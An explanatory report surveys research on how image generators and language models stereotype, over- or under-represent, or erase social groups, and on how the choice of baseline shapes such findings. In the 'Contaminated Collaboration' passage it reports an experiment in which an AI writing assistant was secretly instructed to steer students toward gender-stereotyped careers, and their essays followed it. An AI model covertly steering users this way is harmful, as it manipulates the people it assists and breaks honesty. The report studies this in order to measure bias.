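# Unfair representation: how generative AI stereotypes social groups or leaves them out

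## What counts as unfair representation, and why is it called a harm?

Unfair representation is a term from research on generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a request, known as a prompt. It refers to output that shows social groups wrongly, too rarely, too often or not at all. For example, if someone asks an image generator for "a nurse", the prompt doesn't specify gender, age or skin colour, so the system has to supply an apparent version of each. Over thousands of requests, these details create an overall impression of who nurses are.

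A prompt of this kind is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out details the output has to include. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind study of AI risks and the tests for them, gives the example of a "wedding". Any picture of a wedding will show the clothes and objects of some culture, whether or not the user named one. Text can leave more unspecified. The sentence "The doctor administered the test" does not mention gender, as *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) points out, while a photograph of a doctor can hardly avoid showing it. But a language model that writes a story about the same doctor will usually soon need a name and a pronoun.

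Both kinds of system learn from material that developers collect in bulk, much of it from the web. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion trains on pictures with captions. Developers add random noise to a picture, and the model learns to remove it, guided by the caption. The model can then generate a new picture from pure noise and a new caption. A language model trains on text by repeatedly predicting the next word. When a prompt doesn't specify a detail, either model tends to supply whatever usually accompanied the prompt's words in its training data. If most captioned photographs of nurses show women, most of the generated nurses will probably be women too.

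### Kinds of misrepresentation

In an appendix listing harms, Weidinger and colleagues define unfair representation as "mis-, under-, or over-representing certain identities, groups, or perspectives", or leaving them out altogether. This can happen through stereotypes or by making the members of a group look alike. Their example is again a system that produces more female-looking people when the prompt contains the word "nurse". The same heading covers two related risks, unfair capability distribution and toxic content. Unfair capability distribution means that a system works worse for some groups than for others, such as by giving a poorer answer to a prompt that is not in English. Toxic content includes gore, sexual abuse material and incitement to hatred. A system could avoid both of these risks and still represent groups unfairly, for example by drawing every nurse as a young woman.

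Stereotyping ties a group to a fixed trait, role or setting that the prompt did not ask for. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, found that Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional dress. The same study has a case of under-representation. Of 10,000 pictures made from the prompt "a photo of a person", 3% showed someone Asian, a category that covered East and Southeast Asia, where more than a quarter of the world's people live. (A generated face belongs to nobody, so race and gender in such counts are only what a viewer or a classifier reads from it.)

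*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) gives an example of over-representation. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed White men. In the United States, only 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race.

Erasure means leaving a group out, or removing what makes it distinct. Weidinger and colleagues mention an image generator that produced only Christian churches for "a house of worship", leaving out mosques, temples and synagogues. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) describes a less obvious form, in which the group appears but with the symbols of a dominant culture. A picture of a Hindu wedding with a white gown and a church aisle would be an example. The kinds of unfair representation overlap.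 A generator that makes every nurse a woman over-represents women in that job, leaves out male nurses and ties women to a caring role.

### What a head count misses

Researchers can count some of these faults, and mostly do, but counts can miss others. *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* reports tests of Midjourney and ChatGPT-4 in December 2023 and April 2024. When the prompt asked for a nurse taking care of a patient, the nurses were always female, whereas a prompt for a "critical care nurse" produced a man. The women held patients' hands and comforted them but did not perform medical treatment. Replacing half of them with men would balance the genders, but the images would still show nursing as work without medical skill.

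Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, work through a case in text where there is nobody to count. A system summarises a news article and writes that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". A better summary was available: police officers shot and killed him. To call the first version erasure, in their account, an evaluator has to specify six things:

- the target, meaning who or what has gone missing (here the role of the police);
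- the object of analysis, which is the place to look, in this case the summary;
- the base knowledge that the output ought to reflect, such as the original article;
- the background conditions, a social or historical pattern that ought not to continue, such as media reports that play down police violence;
- an alternative output that does less to continue the pattern;
- the de-emphasis, or how the actual output plays the target down by comparison.

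A single summary can meet this definition. Most earlier work looked for erasure in patterns across many outputs. Liu and colleagues accept that this approach is useful and sometimes necessary, but they question its choice of comparison. One study they review measured how likely a language model was to complete "I am from" with the name of each country, and compared the result with each country's share of the world's English speakers. They ask why the two should match, and why the study shouldn't use, say, each country's share of the model's users instead.

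### Choosing a baseline

Any claim that a group appears too often or too rarely needs a baseline, a distribution to compare the output with. Suppose 87% of US nurses are women, and three image generators each receive the prompt "a nurse" many times.

| Women in the output | Compared with equal shares (50%) | Compared with the workforce (87%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 points above | 13 points above |
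| 87% | 37 points above | no difference |
| 50% | no difference | 37 points below |

The all-female generator misses both baselines. Each of the other two matches one baseline exactly and misses the other by 37 points. More pictures or a better classifier would not settle which of those two is fairer, because the disagreement is about what the pictures ought to show. The choice of baseline also affects which generators count as amplifying a stereotype, meaning that their output is more skewed than the baseline in the direction of the stereotype. The all-female generator does this under both baselines, the one that matches the workforce does it only when the baseline is equal shares, and the evenly split one does it under neither.

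The argument for using the workforce as a baseline is accuracy. Someone illustrating an article about hospital staffing may reasonably want pictures that look like hospitals, and a tool that departs from the facts without warning becomes harder to trust. Comparing output with the workforce also shows how much the system adds to the existing imbalance. But the baseline depends on which country, year and job category someone chooses. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit that sends many set prompts to image generators and counts what comes back, matches "scientist" to an official US category that is 48% female. Physicists alone are about 20% female and psychologists about 75%. Output with 48% women therefore matches scientists as a whole, but is 28 points too high for physicists and 27 too low for psychologists.

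The case for equal shares starts from the objection that unfair treatment may have shaped the workforce itself. Engelmann and Susser recall Safiya Noble's 2013 study of image search, in which "doctors" brought up mostly men and "nurses" mostly women. The results were more or less accurate for the United States at the time, but they arguably also reinforced an association that gives women lower status. That is a reason to prefer results that are less accurate and more mixed. Engelmann and Susser acknowledge reasonable arguments on the other side and think the public should decide such cases collectively. Equal shares also pose a practical problem, because somebody has to choose the groups. AlDahoul and colleagues built a version of Stable Diffusion XL that gives each of six racial categories about a sixth of the pictures, and a different list of categories would produce a different mix of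 people.

For scenes from the past, the obvious baseline is the historical record. A picture of the US Senate in 1850 with as many women as men would satisfy equal shares but mislead anyone who took it for history, and Google's Gemini image generator made errors of this sort in 2024. A fourth baseline, the training data, can help show where a skew comes from, but not which distribution would be acceptable. AlDahoul and colleagues compared their 10,000 pictures of "a person" with 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, the collection behind Stable Diffusion. White people made up 63% of the faces in the data and 47% in the output, while men made up half of the data and 65% of the output. The generator had reduced one imbalance and introduced another, so the training data is at best part of the explanation.

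Some studies switch between baselines. *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers* scores pictures from the image generator DALL-E for the balance of men and women, with an even split earning the full 5 points. The pictures averaged 3.2, well short of an even split, but the paper then describes this as a good match for the US physician workforce, which is 37% female and would score about 3.7.

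### Why portrayal counts as a harm

Research on AI fairness long focused on distributive harm, in which a system's decision deprives someone of a job, a loan or a service. Representational harm lies in how a system portrays a group, even if nobody is refused anything. There are two arguments for calling this a harm, and they need different kinds of support.

According to the first, a demeaning or stereotyped portrayal is already an injustice. Engelmann and Susser draw on the political theorist Nancy Fraser, who holds that a just society lets its adult members deal with one another as peers. To do that, people need money, but they also need to be free of established patterns of value that rank some kinds of people below others. Portrayals are part of these patterns. On this view, accuracy is the wrong test, because an accurate picture can help keep an unjust hierarchy in place, while an inaccurate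 one may be harmless if it lowers nobody's standing. Judging accuracy also requires an authority to say what a group is really like, but members of a group often disagree about that, and even the group's boundaries may be disputed.

There is no established way to measure equal standing. Fraser herself denies that any algorithmic method could calculate it, and Engelmann and Susser leave the judgement to public debate. That may well be right as political theory, but it gives little help to an engineer who has to decide whether a model is ready for release.

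The second argument is about consequences. People pick up ideas about who belongs in which job from pictures and stories, and these beliefs can influence what they aim for and how they treat others, including when they hire. Each step can be tested, but experiments so far have mainly examined the first, how what people see affects what they believe.

### Experiments on viewers and readers

Glickman and Sharot tested how Stable Diffusion's images affect people's judgments in an experiment with 100 participants. On each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six people (White, Asian and Black, with one man and one woman from each group) and clicked on the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed Stable Diffusion's images of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. The share of participants' choices that were White men rose from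 32.36% to 38.20%. In a control group that viewed fractals instead, it went from 28.42% to 27.28%, which is not a significant change.

A shift of about six points after such short glances is notable, and the exposure resembles scrolling through a feed. Still, participants answered the same question soon afterwards, and Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the effect lasts. The pictures also came from an older model, and a current generator with a different mix of faces might produce a smaller effect or none.

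AlDahoul and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments to test whether generated faces could make people's estimates less stereotyped as well as more so. US participants saw six faces, either a uniform set from the ordinary model or a varied set from a modified one, and then estimated a percentage, such as how many US accountants are men or how many Middle Eastern men have beards. Compared with seeing no pictures, the varied sets led to less stereotyped estimates in all four experiments, and the uniform sets led to more stereotyped estimates in three. In the other experiment, which asked about the share of White people among chefs, dietitians and journalists, the uniform sets had no significant effect. Telling participants that an artist rather than an AI system had made the pictures made no significant difference, so labelling images as AI-generated would probably not protect viewers.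 However, a less stereotyped estimate is not necessarily more accurate, and seeing six faces and immediately answering a question differs greatly from everyday exposure.

Some evidence suggests that pictures do this more strongly than words. Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 people in the United States look up occupations on Google, some through images and others through news text, and then rate how strongly they associated each occupation with one gender. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), ratings were on average 0.06 stronger after image searches, a small effect. The difference was much larger for the occupation "model", which was rated 0.32 towards female after text searches and 0.62 after image searches. The experiment used search results, not AI output, so it applies to image generators only to the extent that their pictures are similarly skewed.

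In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some with a neutral AI assistant, and some with an assistant secretly instructed to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones. The researchers counted a suggestion as stereotyped if more than 60% of US workers in that job were of the graduate's gender. With the biased assistant, 71.4% of the essays contained a stereotyped suggestion, compared with 45% without AI and 39% with the neutral assistant. The biased assistant also led students to write fewer sentences about goals and achievement when describing the women, while descriptions of the men hardly changed.

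Hossain and colleagues built the bias in on purpose, so their result shows that a skew can pass from an assistant into its user's writing, but not how skewed ordinary assistants are. They also discuss an earlier experiment by Wambsganss and colleagues, on German-language peer review, in which the assistant had no measurable gender bias and none appeared in the students' texts. The figure for Hossain and colleagues' neutral assistant was low because, when it wrote essays by itself, it suggested typically male jobs to men and women equally often. It did so 67.5% of the time, so its suggestions still leaned towards typically male jobs.

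### How much of this anyone tests

Experiments on people are rare. Weidinger and colleagues gathered the evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023 and found 83 of representation harms. Sixty of these covered only text, although image generators were already in wide use. Seventeen per cent were about bias in binary gender and occupation, such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman, and many others tested only for gender or skin colour. Age, disability, religion, nationality and social class got little attention. A follow-up paper, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations of all kinds. It again found few outside text, and few that considered the setting in which people use a system.

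*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers. Most assess the model or its output, and many have no clear connection to where people experience harm. The measures also tend to lack guidance on thresholds, so a developer who learns that a generator depicts a group 13 points above its share of the workforce may not be able to tell whether that is too much.

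*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared 186 reports that developers published with new models to 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders, on seven topics that include bias and representational harm. On a scale from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a fully explained one, the developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the outside evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap comes from selection, since outside papers were included because they evaluated something, and developers' reports because a model had been released. Selection does not explain the decline in developers' reporting over time as easily. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models and only vaguely for its most recent one, and Reuel and colleagues see similar trends at Google and Anthropic, although the average across developers rose again in the last quarter they covered. One employee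 of a commercial developer told them that bias was not a priority and, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay".

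## Do image generators exaggerate the differences between groups?

Researchers first looked for stereotype amplification in Stable Diffusion, because anyone could download the model and search its training data. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) published one of the early audits, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. They gave version 1.4 twenty prompts beginning "a photo of the face of" and made 100 images with each. Ten prompts used a description, such as "an attractive person" or "a poor person", and the other ten named an occupation.

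### Labelling faces that belong to nobody

To compare the images with labour statistics, the researchers had to give each face an apparent race and gender. They used CLIP, a model that turns a picture into a vector (a long list of numbers) in such a way that similar pictures get similar vectors. The labelling had three steps:

1. They took photographs from the Chicago Face Dataset, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender. The sample had 100 photographs each of Asian, Black and white people for the race labels, and 75 each of men and women for the gender labels.
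2. They ran each group's photographs through CLIP and averaged the vectors. This gave one average for "white", one for "female" and so on.
3. They ran every generated image through CLIP and assigned it to the race and the gender with the closest average.

This method has no category for unclear cases. It counts a face as white even if the face is only slightly closer to the white average than to the others, so it could classify a fairly mixed set of faces as almost uniform. Bianchi and colleagues chose CLIP because it is a component of Stable Diffusion and they wanted to learn how the system itself represents these faces, which may differ from what a viewer sees.

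By this measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. Every generated nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was female. The results for cooks and chefs are harder to explain as exaggeration of real differences. In the United States, a larger share of cooks than of chefs are white, but most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the generated chefs were white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks. Descriptions such as "a terrorist" have no workforce to compare them with, so the researchers judged those pictures by eye. "A terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards, and "a thug" produced dark-skinned men.

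Stable Diffusion had a default for household objects too. The researchers generated pictures of objects with no location, and then "in North America", "in Asia" and "in Africa", and again compared CLIP vectors. When the prompt gave no location, 99% of the pictures of "a front door", 96% of the kitchens and all of the backyards were closest to the North American average. The continental averages also came from Stable Diffusion's pictures, however, so the test compares the model's default doors with the North American doors it generates, not with photos of real ones.

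### Asking for the opposite

Bianchi and colleagues also tried to write prompts that countered the stereotypes. Most of the images for "a white poor person" still showed people with darker skin and added a few features such as blue eyes. "An African man and his mansion" produced a simple or broken-down house, and "a wealthy African man and his house" put the man in a suit but showed the same kind of house. Google's image search, by contrast, could find a photograph of an African man in front of an ornate house. Adding "from diverse cultures" to the prompt made images of software developers and flight attendants more varied, but had little effect on images of "a terrorist".

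In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) counted how often images showed a different gender from the one in the prompt. When they asked the first version of Stable Diffusion for "a male receptionist", 53% of the images showed women, and when they asked for "a female police officer", 24% showed men. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time, the error rates they report for such prompts were mostly around 5%.

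OpenAI had filtered and rebalanced DALL-E's training data to reduce stereotypes. Bianchi and colleagues found that its pictures of occupations did include a range of skin tones and of masculine and feminine features, but that other stereotypes remained. Houses looked more worn next to "an African man" than next to "an American man". For "a disabled woman leading a meeting", DALL-E showed a visibly disabled woman listening to somebody else, although it showed "a blonde woman leading a meeting" as requested. The researchers picked these examples because they were striking, so they show that such failures occurred but not how often. The variety in occupations was also unreliable. Naik and Nushi got almost no women from DALL-E 2 for "chief executive officer" or "computer programmer".

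### Newer versions of Stable Diffusion

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown tested whether the problem shrank in later versions of Stable Diffusion. They generated 8,000 images with four versions of the model, covering 20 occupations, half historically male and half historically female. They phrased the prompt for each occupation in five ways, such as "a headshot of a nurse" and "a person working as a nurse". They labeled the faces with DeepFace, a free program that estimates gender, race and age.

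| Version, oldest to newest | Images showing men |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | 81.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% |

The US workforce is about half male when averaged over the same 20 occupations, so every version showed far too many men. Programmers are 78% male in the workforce but were 97 to 100% male in the images. Some of the biggest gaps were in jobs that women mostly do. Women make up 92% of hair stylists in the United States but only 31% of those in SDXL's pictures. The share of faces labelled white rose from 56.7% in the oldest version to 62.0% in the newest.

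### Two results that don't fit together

In both audits, Stable Diffusion exaggerated the share of men in jobs such as programming, but the results conflict for jobs held mostly by women. Bianchi and colleagues found that the images for several of these jobs showed only women. Across the ten historically female jobs that Gupta and Brown tested, 57.6% of the images showed men.

The choice of occupations accounts for some of this. Gupta and Brown count cleaning as a historically female job, although women make up only 46% of cleaners in their baseline. The generated cleaners were 80 to 92% male, and the male share drops to about 54% across the other nine jobs. Bianchi and colleagues instead asked for "a housekeeper", a word much more strongly associated with women.

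But both studies include nurses, and the models used for nurses were almost the same. Version 1.5 is version 1.4 with more training on a selection of higher-quality images. Still, the nurses were 100% female in one study and 65% in the other.

Differences in wording might explain part of the gap. Bianchi and colleagues asked only for faces, while Gupta and Brown sometimes asked for people at work. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* that small changes like this can reverse a result. Their prompt "a portrait photo of an attorney" usually produced an image of a man, while "a photo of an attorney at work" more often produced one of a woman.

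Naik and Nushi provide a useful check because three paid annotators labelled each of their images. Naik and Nushi's prompt for the first version of Stable Diffusion was "a photo of a nurse", which was also one of Gupta and Brown's five phrasings. Almost all of the nurses and housekeepers were women. This supports the earlier audit and suggests that DeepFace may have labelled some women as men, although Gupta and Brown's other four phrasings could also have produced more men.

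Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace on only 50 images, which one of them labelled by eye. DeepFace gave the same label for 48. With a sample this small, its true error rate could be as high as about 14%. The check can't rule out the extreme case where all of those errors were women labelled as men in the historically female jobs. In that case, the male share for those jobs would fall from 57.6% to about 30%. The researchers also ran DeepFace with a setting that returns a label even when the program finds no face, though they report that it found one in every image.

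Image size may also have affected the results. Gupta and Brown generated every image at 512 by 512 pixels so that an ordinary graphics card could handle the work. SDXL is designed for 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and can crop or distort people at smaller sizes. The smaller size may therefore explain part of its high male share, which weakens the claim that Stable Diffusion got worse before it got better. However, version 3 Medium is also meant for larger images, and it had the lowest male share of the four. Version 1.5 was made for 512 pixels, so size doesn't explain its male nurses.

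The excess of men in male-dominated jobs is too large and consistent for these problems to explain. How often Stable Diffusion shows men as hair stylists or nurses is much less certain.

### What the model adds to its training data

A model learns to imitate its training data, so it is odd that its output should be more skewed than that data. This is the paradox in the title of Seshadri and colleagues' paper. They compared generated pictures with training pictures, a different baseline from the workforce, and measured amplification for each occupation as

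amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. If 25% of the engineers in the training data are women but only 10% of the generated ones, amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The researchers used 62 occupations and four prompts, with 500 images for each combination, and labelled gender with CLIP. They discarded images for which CLIP's estimate was less than 90% certain.

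On average, Stable Diffusion 1.4 seemed to amplify the skew in its training data by 12.57 points, but much of this came from differences between the training captions and the test prompts. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned it, but only 30% of those for male mechanics did. A test prompt such as "a photo of a mechanic at work" leaves gender out, so the fairer comparison is with captions that also leave it out. Among engineers, women appeared in 40% of the training pictures whose captions mentioned gender. They appeared in 10% of the rest, the same share as in the model's pictures.

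Captions also contain details that the prompts lack, and they can use the same words in different senses. For example, many of the "presidents" in the training data ran companies or clubs, while the model usually drew the leader of a country. So the researchers also selected the captions closest in wording to the prompts.

| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
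| All that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Those closest to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Those closest to the prompts and without gender words | 4.35 points |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared. The remainder ranged from 1.11 points for the prompt "a photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "a portrait photo of". When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 for captions without gender words. So the model mostly reproduces the patterns in its data, including the tendency for captions without gender words to go with more stereotyped pictures.

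This changes little for someone using the generator. A user who types "an engineer" still gets a woman in one image out of ten, and the comparison with the workforce stays the same. The calculation also leaves out occupations that skew toward one gender in the training data and the other in the output, so it can't explain why a generator would show mostly male hair stylists.

### Commercial generators

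Early versions of Stable Diffusion are a poor guide to the products most people use. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial models in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1, Google's Imagen 4 and xAI's Grok 2. Each model produced one image for each of 75 prompts asking for people at work, with 25 prompts for each of three types of job. An AI system judged whether the person in each image was a man. A human rater checked 140 of the images and agreed with the AI system on 96.4% of them.

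| Type of job | Men in the US workforce | Men in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Neither | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the generators amplify stereotypes about occupations, but the figures support this only for the male jobs. In the female jobs, the images had a slightly higher share of men than the workforce, which weakens the stereotype a little. A general tilt towards men fits all three rows better, and the tilt was largest for jobs without a strong stereotype.

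The share of men also varied by model, from 46.7% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% for Recraft V3. With at most 75 images per model, each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the exact ranking means little. Contreras works for the company that makes the testing software. The audit is also harder to repeat because Contreras has not published the full set of prompts.

Averages across generators can hide large errors in opposite directions. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* compares generated pictures of doctors in adult critical care with the US profession, where 27.3% of fully qualified specialists are women. Women made up 78.3% of the doctors in DALL-E 3's pictures, 19.7% in Stable Diffusion 3.0's and 9.3% in Midjourney 6.0's. The average of the three is about 36%, which looks reasonable even though DALL-E 3's figure was 51 points too high and the other two were too low.

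*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five generators with German employment statistics and found no overall exaggeration of group differences. DALL-E 3 produced about as many women as men, and most of the models showed more women in technical jobs than the German workforce has. But the comparison was by broad sector, where errors can cancel out. A generator that drew only female nurses and only male surgeons could still match the health sector as a whole. The prompt's language also affected the results, particularly for race. White faces made up 68% of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's output for English prompts and 97% for German ones.

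Describing a job instead of naming it seems to help somewhat. Klassert and colleagues found that prompts such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession", together with prompts for groups, gave a more even mix than "an accountant". In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a collection of generated images, the share of men in Midjourney's pictures fell from 82.1% when the prompt named the occupation to 65.7% when it described the role. That test covered 67 occupations, but with only one image per occupation for each type of prompt.

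Image generators can default to one group even more strongly when the prompt doesn't mention an occupation. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) used "a person" and three similar prompts to make 3,200 images with the versions of GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image available in January 2026. DeepFace labelled about 96% of the people from each model as white. 93.7% of the people in Gemini's images were women, while 70.6% of those in GPT Image's were men. GPT Image's gender split also depended heavily on the wording, with 99.2% men for "a human being" but 72.5% women for "someone".

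The Gemini result is also relevant to the dispute over nurses, because it shows that DeepFace can label large numbers of women as women, at least in sharp, photorealistic portraits. There is more reason to doubt DeepFace's race labels. When Balestri measured skin colour directly, it varied more among Gemini's people than the label "white" suggests, though blush and other make-up may have affected the measurements. Balestri also used the developers' programming interfaces, so results may differ in consumer apps, which may change the prompt before the model receives it.

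Human coders avoid some of these problems. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, labelled images from DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and SDXL by hand, following a plan they had registered in advance. Across the three generators, women outnumbered men for "a person" and "a warm person", but not for "a competent person", where men were the majority. A single adjective can therefore produce a familiar stereotype even when the default favours women.

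The coders also found that women's faces took up less of the picture than men's, and that women smiled more intensely and tilted their heads more. Earlier research links all three to lower status. Seniority can also affect who appears. In *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, two doctors labelled 4,400 images of staff in anaesthesia, pain medicine and intensive care from four generators, including DALL-E 3 and Gemini. Men made up 68.5% of the staff on average, but up to 90% of those in leadership positions. People over 60 made up less than 3% of the images, and most of them were leaders.

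## How do language models stereotype groups or leave them out?

Researchers can ask a language model directly about a stereotype, which they can't do with an image generator, and most tests have worked roughly this way. In BBQ, a widely used test, a model reads a description of two people and answers a question such as which of them is bad at maths. The description doesn't say, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) note in *StereoTales* that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, scored 99.7% on BBQ.

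A model with a near-perfect score on a stereotype test can still write the same stereotype into a story. The test question makes the stereotype obvious and has only one correct answer. In a story, the model has to give the main character a job, an income and a place to live, and no single choice is a mistake. One story about a Jewish banker is unremarkable. The stereotype is visible only if Jewish characters work in finance far more often than other characters do, which someone checking stories one at a time would miss.

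### How StereoTales finds an association

Le Jeune and colleagues collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models made by ten providers. Six of the seven authors work for Giskard, a company that tests AI systems and so benefits when tests turn up problems, but they have released the stories and the code for others to check. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. There were 79 possible values across 19 attributes, which made 2,844 prompts. Native speakers translated them into ten languages.
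2. Each model wrote one story of about 200 words for every prompt.
3. Three language models read each story and recorded the character's other attributes, such as age, education and job.
4. For every pair of values, the researchers calculated the lift:

lift = P(b | a) / P(b)

Here, a is the value that the prompt fixed and b is a value that the model added. If 8% of the characters in all the stories with a fixed religion work in finance, but 20% of the Jewish characters do, the lift is 20 / 8 = 2.5. The researchers counted an association if the lift was at least 2 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of comparisons. They found 1,580 associations.

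The baseline in this calculation is the model's own average, so if a model almost never writes about disabled people, whatever the prompt, the lift won't show it. The threshold also misses some skews towards common values. If 60% of all characters are women, a job in which every character is a woman has a lift of only 1.67.

### Which stereotypes recur

Many of the associations are harmless, such as the one between old age and retirement. To separate these from harmful stereotypes, Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom. Each person rated 50 associations from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that the association reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each association, which counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4.

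By this standard, all 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, alongside about 200 harmless ones. Every model linked non-binary characters to the arts and creative industries. Twelve gave Jewish characters jobs in finance unusually often, and ten made high earners Jewish unusually often. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, so they probably come from something the models share, such as similar training data. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and models with higher user ratings had, if anything, slightly more harmful associations.

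The direction of an association can matter. Only three models gave women administrative jobs unusually often, but characters with administrative support jobs were unusually often women in all ten languages.

A prompt that forbade stereotypical depictions led to fewer harmful associations than a neutral prompt, but one that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters led to about as many as the neutral prompt.

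### Different languages, different stereotypes

About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. They linked living in the countryside with being illiterate almost only in languages associated with developing countries. French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful associations, including one about immigration, although Dutch is not closely related to the other two. This suggests that the models pick up stereotypes from a region's culture rather than from the structure of its language.

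Some of the apparent differences may come from small samples. Each model wrote only 36 stories per fixed value in each language, so an association could exist in a language and still fail the significance test. Le Jeune and colleagues also compared the languages more directly by counting harmful associations about particular groups. Prompts in a given language generally produced more such associations about minorities in the countries where people speak it, and fewer about the majority.

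Christians were an exception. The models wrote more harmful associations about them in the seven languages where Christians are the majority. The researchers' explanation for English is that the models often made Christian characters working-class Latin Americans, then applied stereotypes about that group. The method records which attributes occur together but can't establish which one a stereotype is about.

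### Where people and models disagree about harm

The 23 models rated the same associations, and their average ratings broadly agreed with those of the human raters, with a rank correlation of 0.62 (1 would be perfect agreement). The models rated stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education, employment and income as slightly less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful. The differences were at most 0.31 points on the five-point scale. But education, employment and income were also among the attributes with the most harmful associations, so a developer who uses a language model to screen stories for stereotypes would get the least help with attributes that the models often stereotype.

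The human ratings are also a narrow standard, since all the raters lived in the UK and about 90% were white. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a uniform panel because they expected raters from many countries to disagree sharply. They regard their count of harmful associations as a minimum, since British raters may not recognise a stereotype that matters in India or Ukraine. The count is a minimum only if raters elsewhere would add associations to the list and remove none.

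### One typical worker for each job

Measuring whether a model leaves a group out altogether requires an outside baseline. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the US workforce. The researchers asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium for profiles of people in 41 occupations, each with a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography. Each model wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, except DeepSeek, which wrote 1,000. Every request went into a separate conversation, so a model couldn't adjust a profile to balance earlier ones.

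In many occupations, nearly all the profiles described the same kind of person. The table gives the share of profiles with the most common gender and race in the median occupation.

| Model | Most common gender | Most common race |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Medium | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% |

Real occupations are far more mixed than in the models' output. The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, which for gender is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 for an even split. Gender entropy averaged 0.66 in the real workforce, 0.45 for Gemini and between 0.15 and 0.30 for the other three models.

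Language models sometimes reverse gender stereotypes about occupations. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender in the profiles was the minority in the workforce, and in 20 of those 27 the profiles had too many women. Women are 23% of US chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini also made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in the workforce. But the profiles of truck drivers, construction workers and electricians were even more male than the workforce. The image generators in earlier audits mostly overrepresented men, so a correction designed for images may not suit text.

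The results for race were more lopsided. On average across models and occupations, Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 percentage points and Asian workers by 12, while white workers were underrepresented by 31 and Black workers by 9. The Asian average depends heavily on a few occupations. Mistral, for example, overstated the Asian share of biologists by 87 points, but in an occupation with a typical share of Asian workers, three of the four models slightly underrepresented them.

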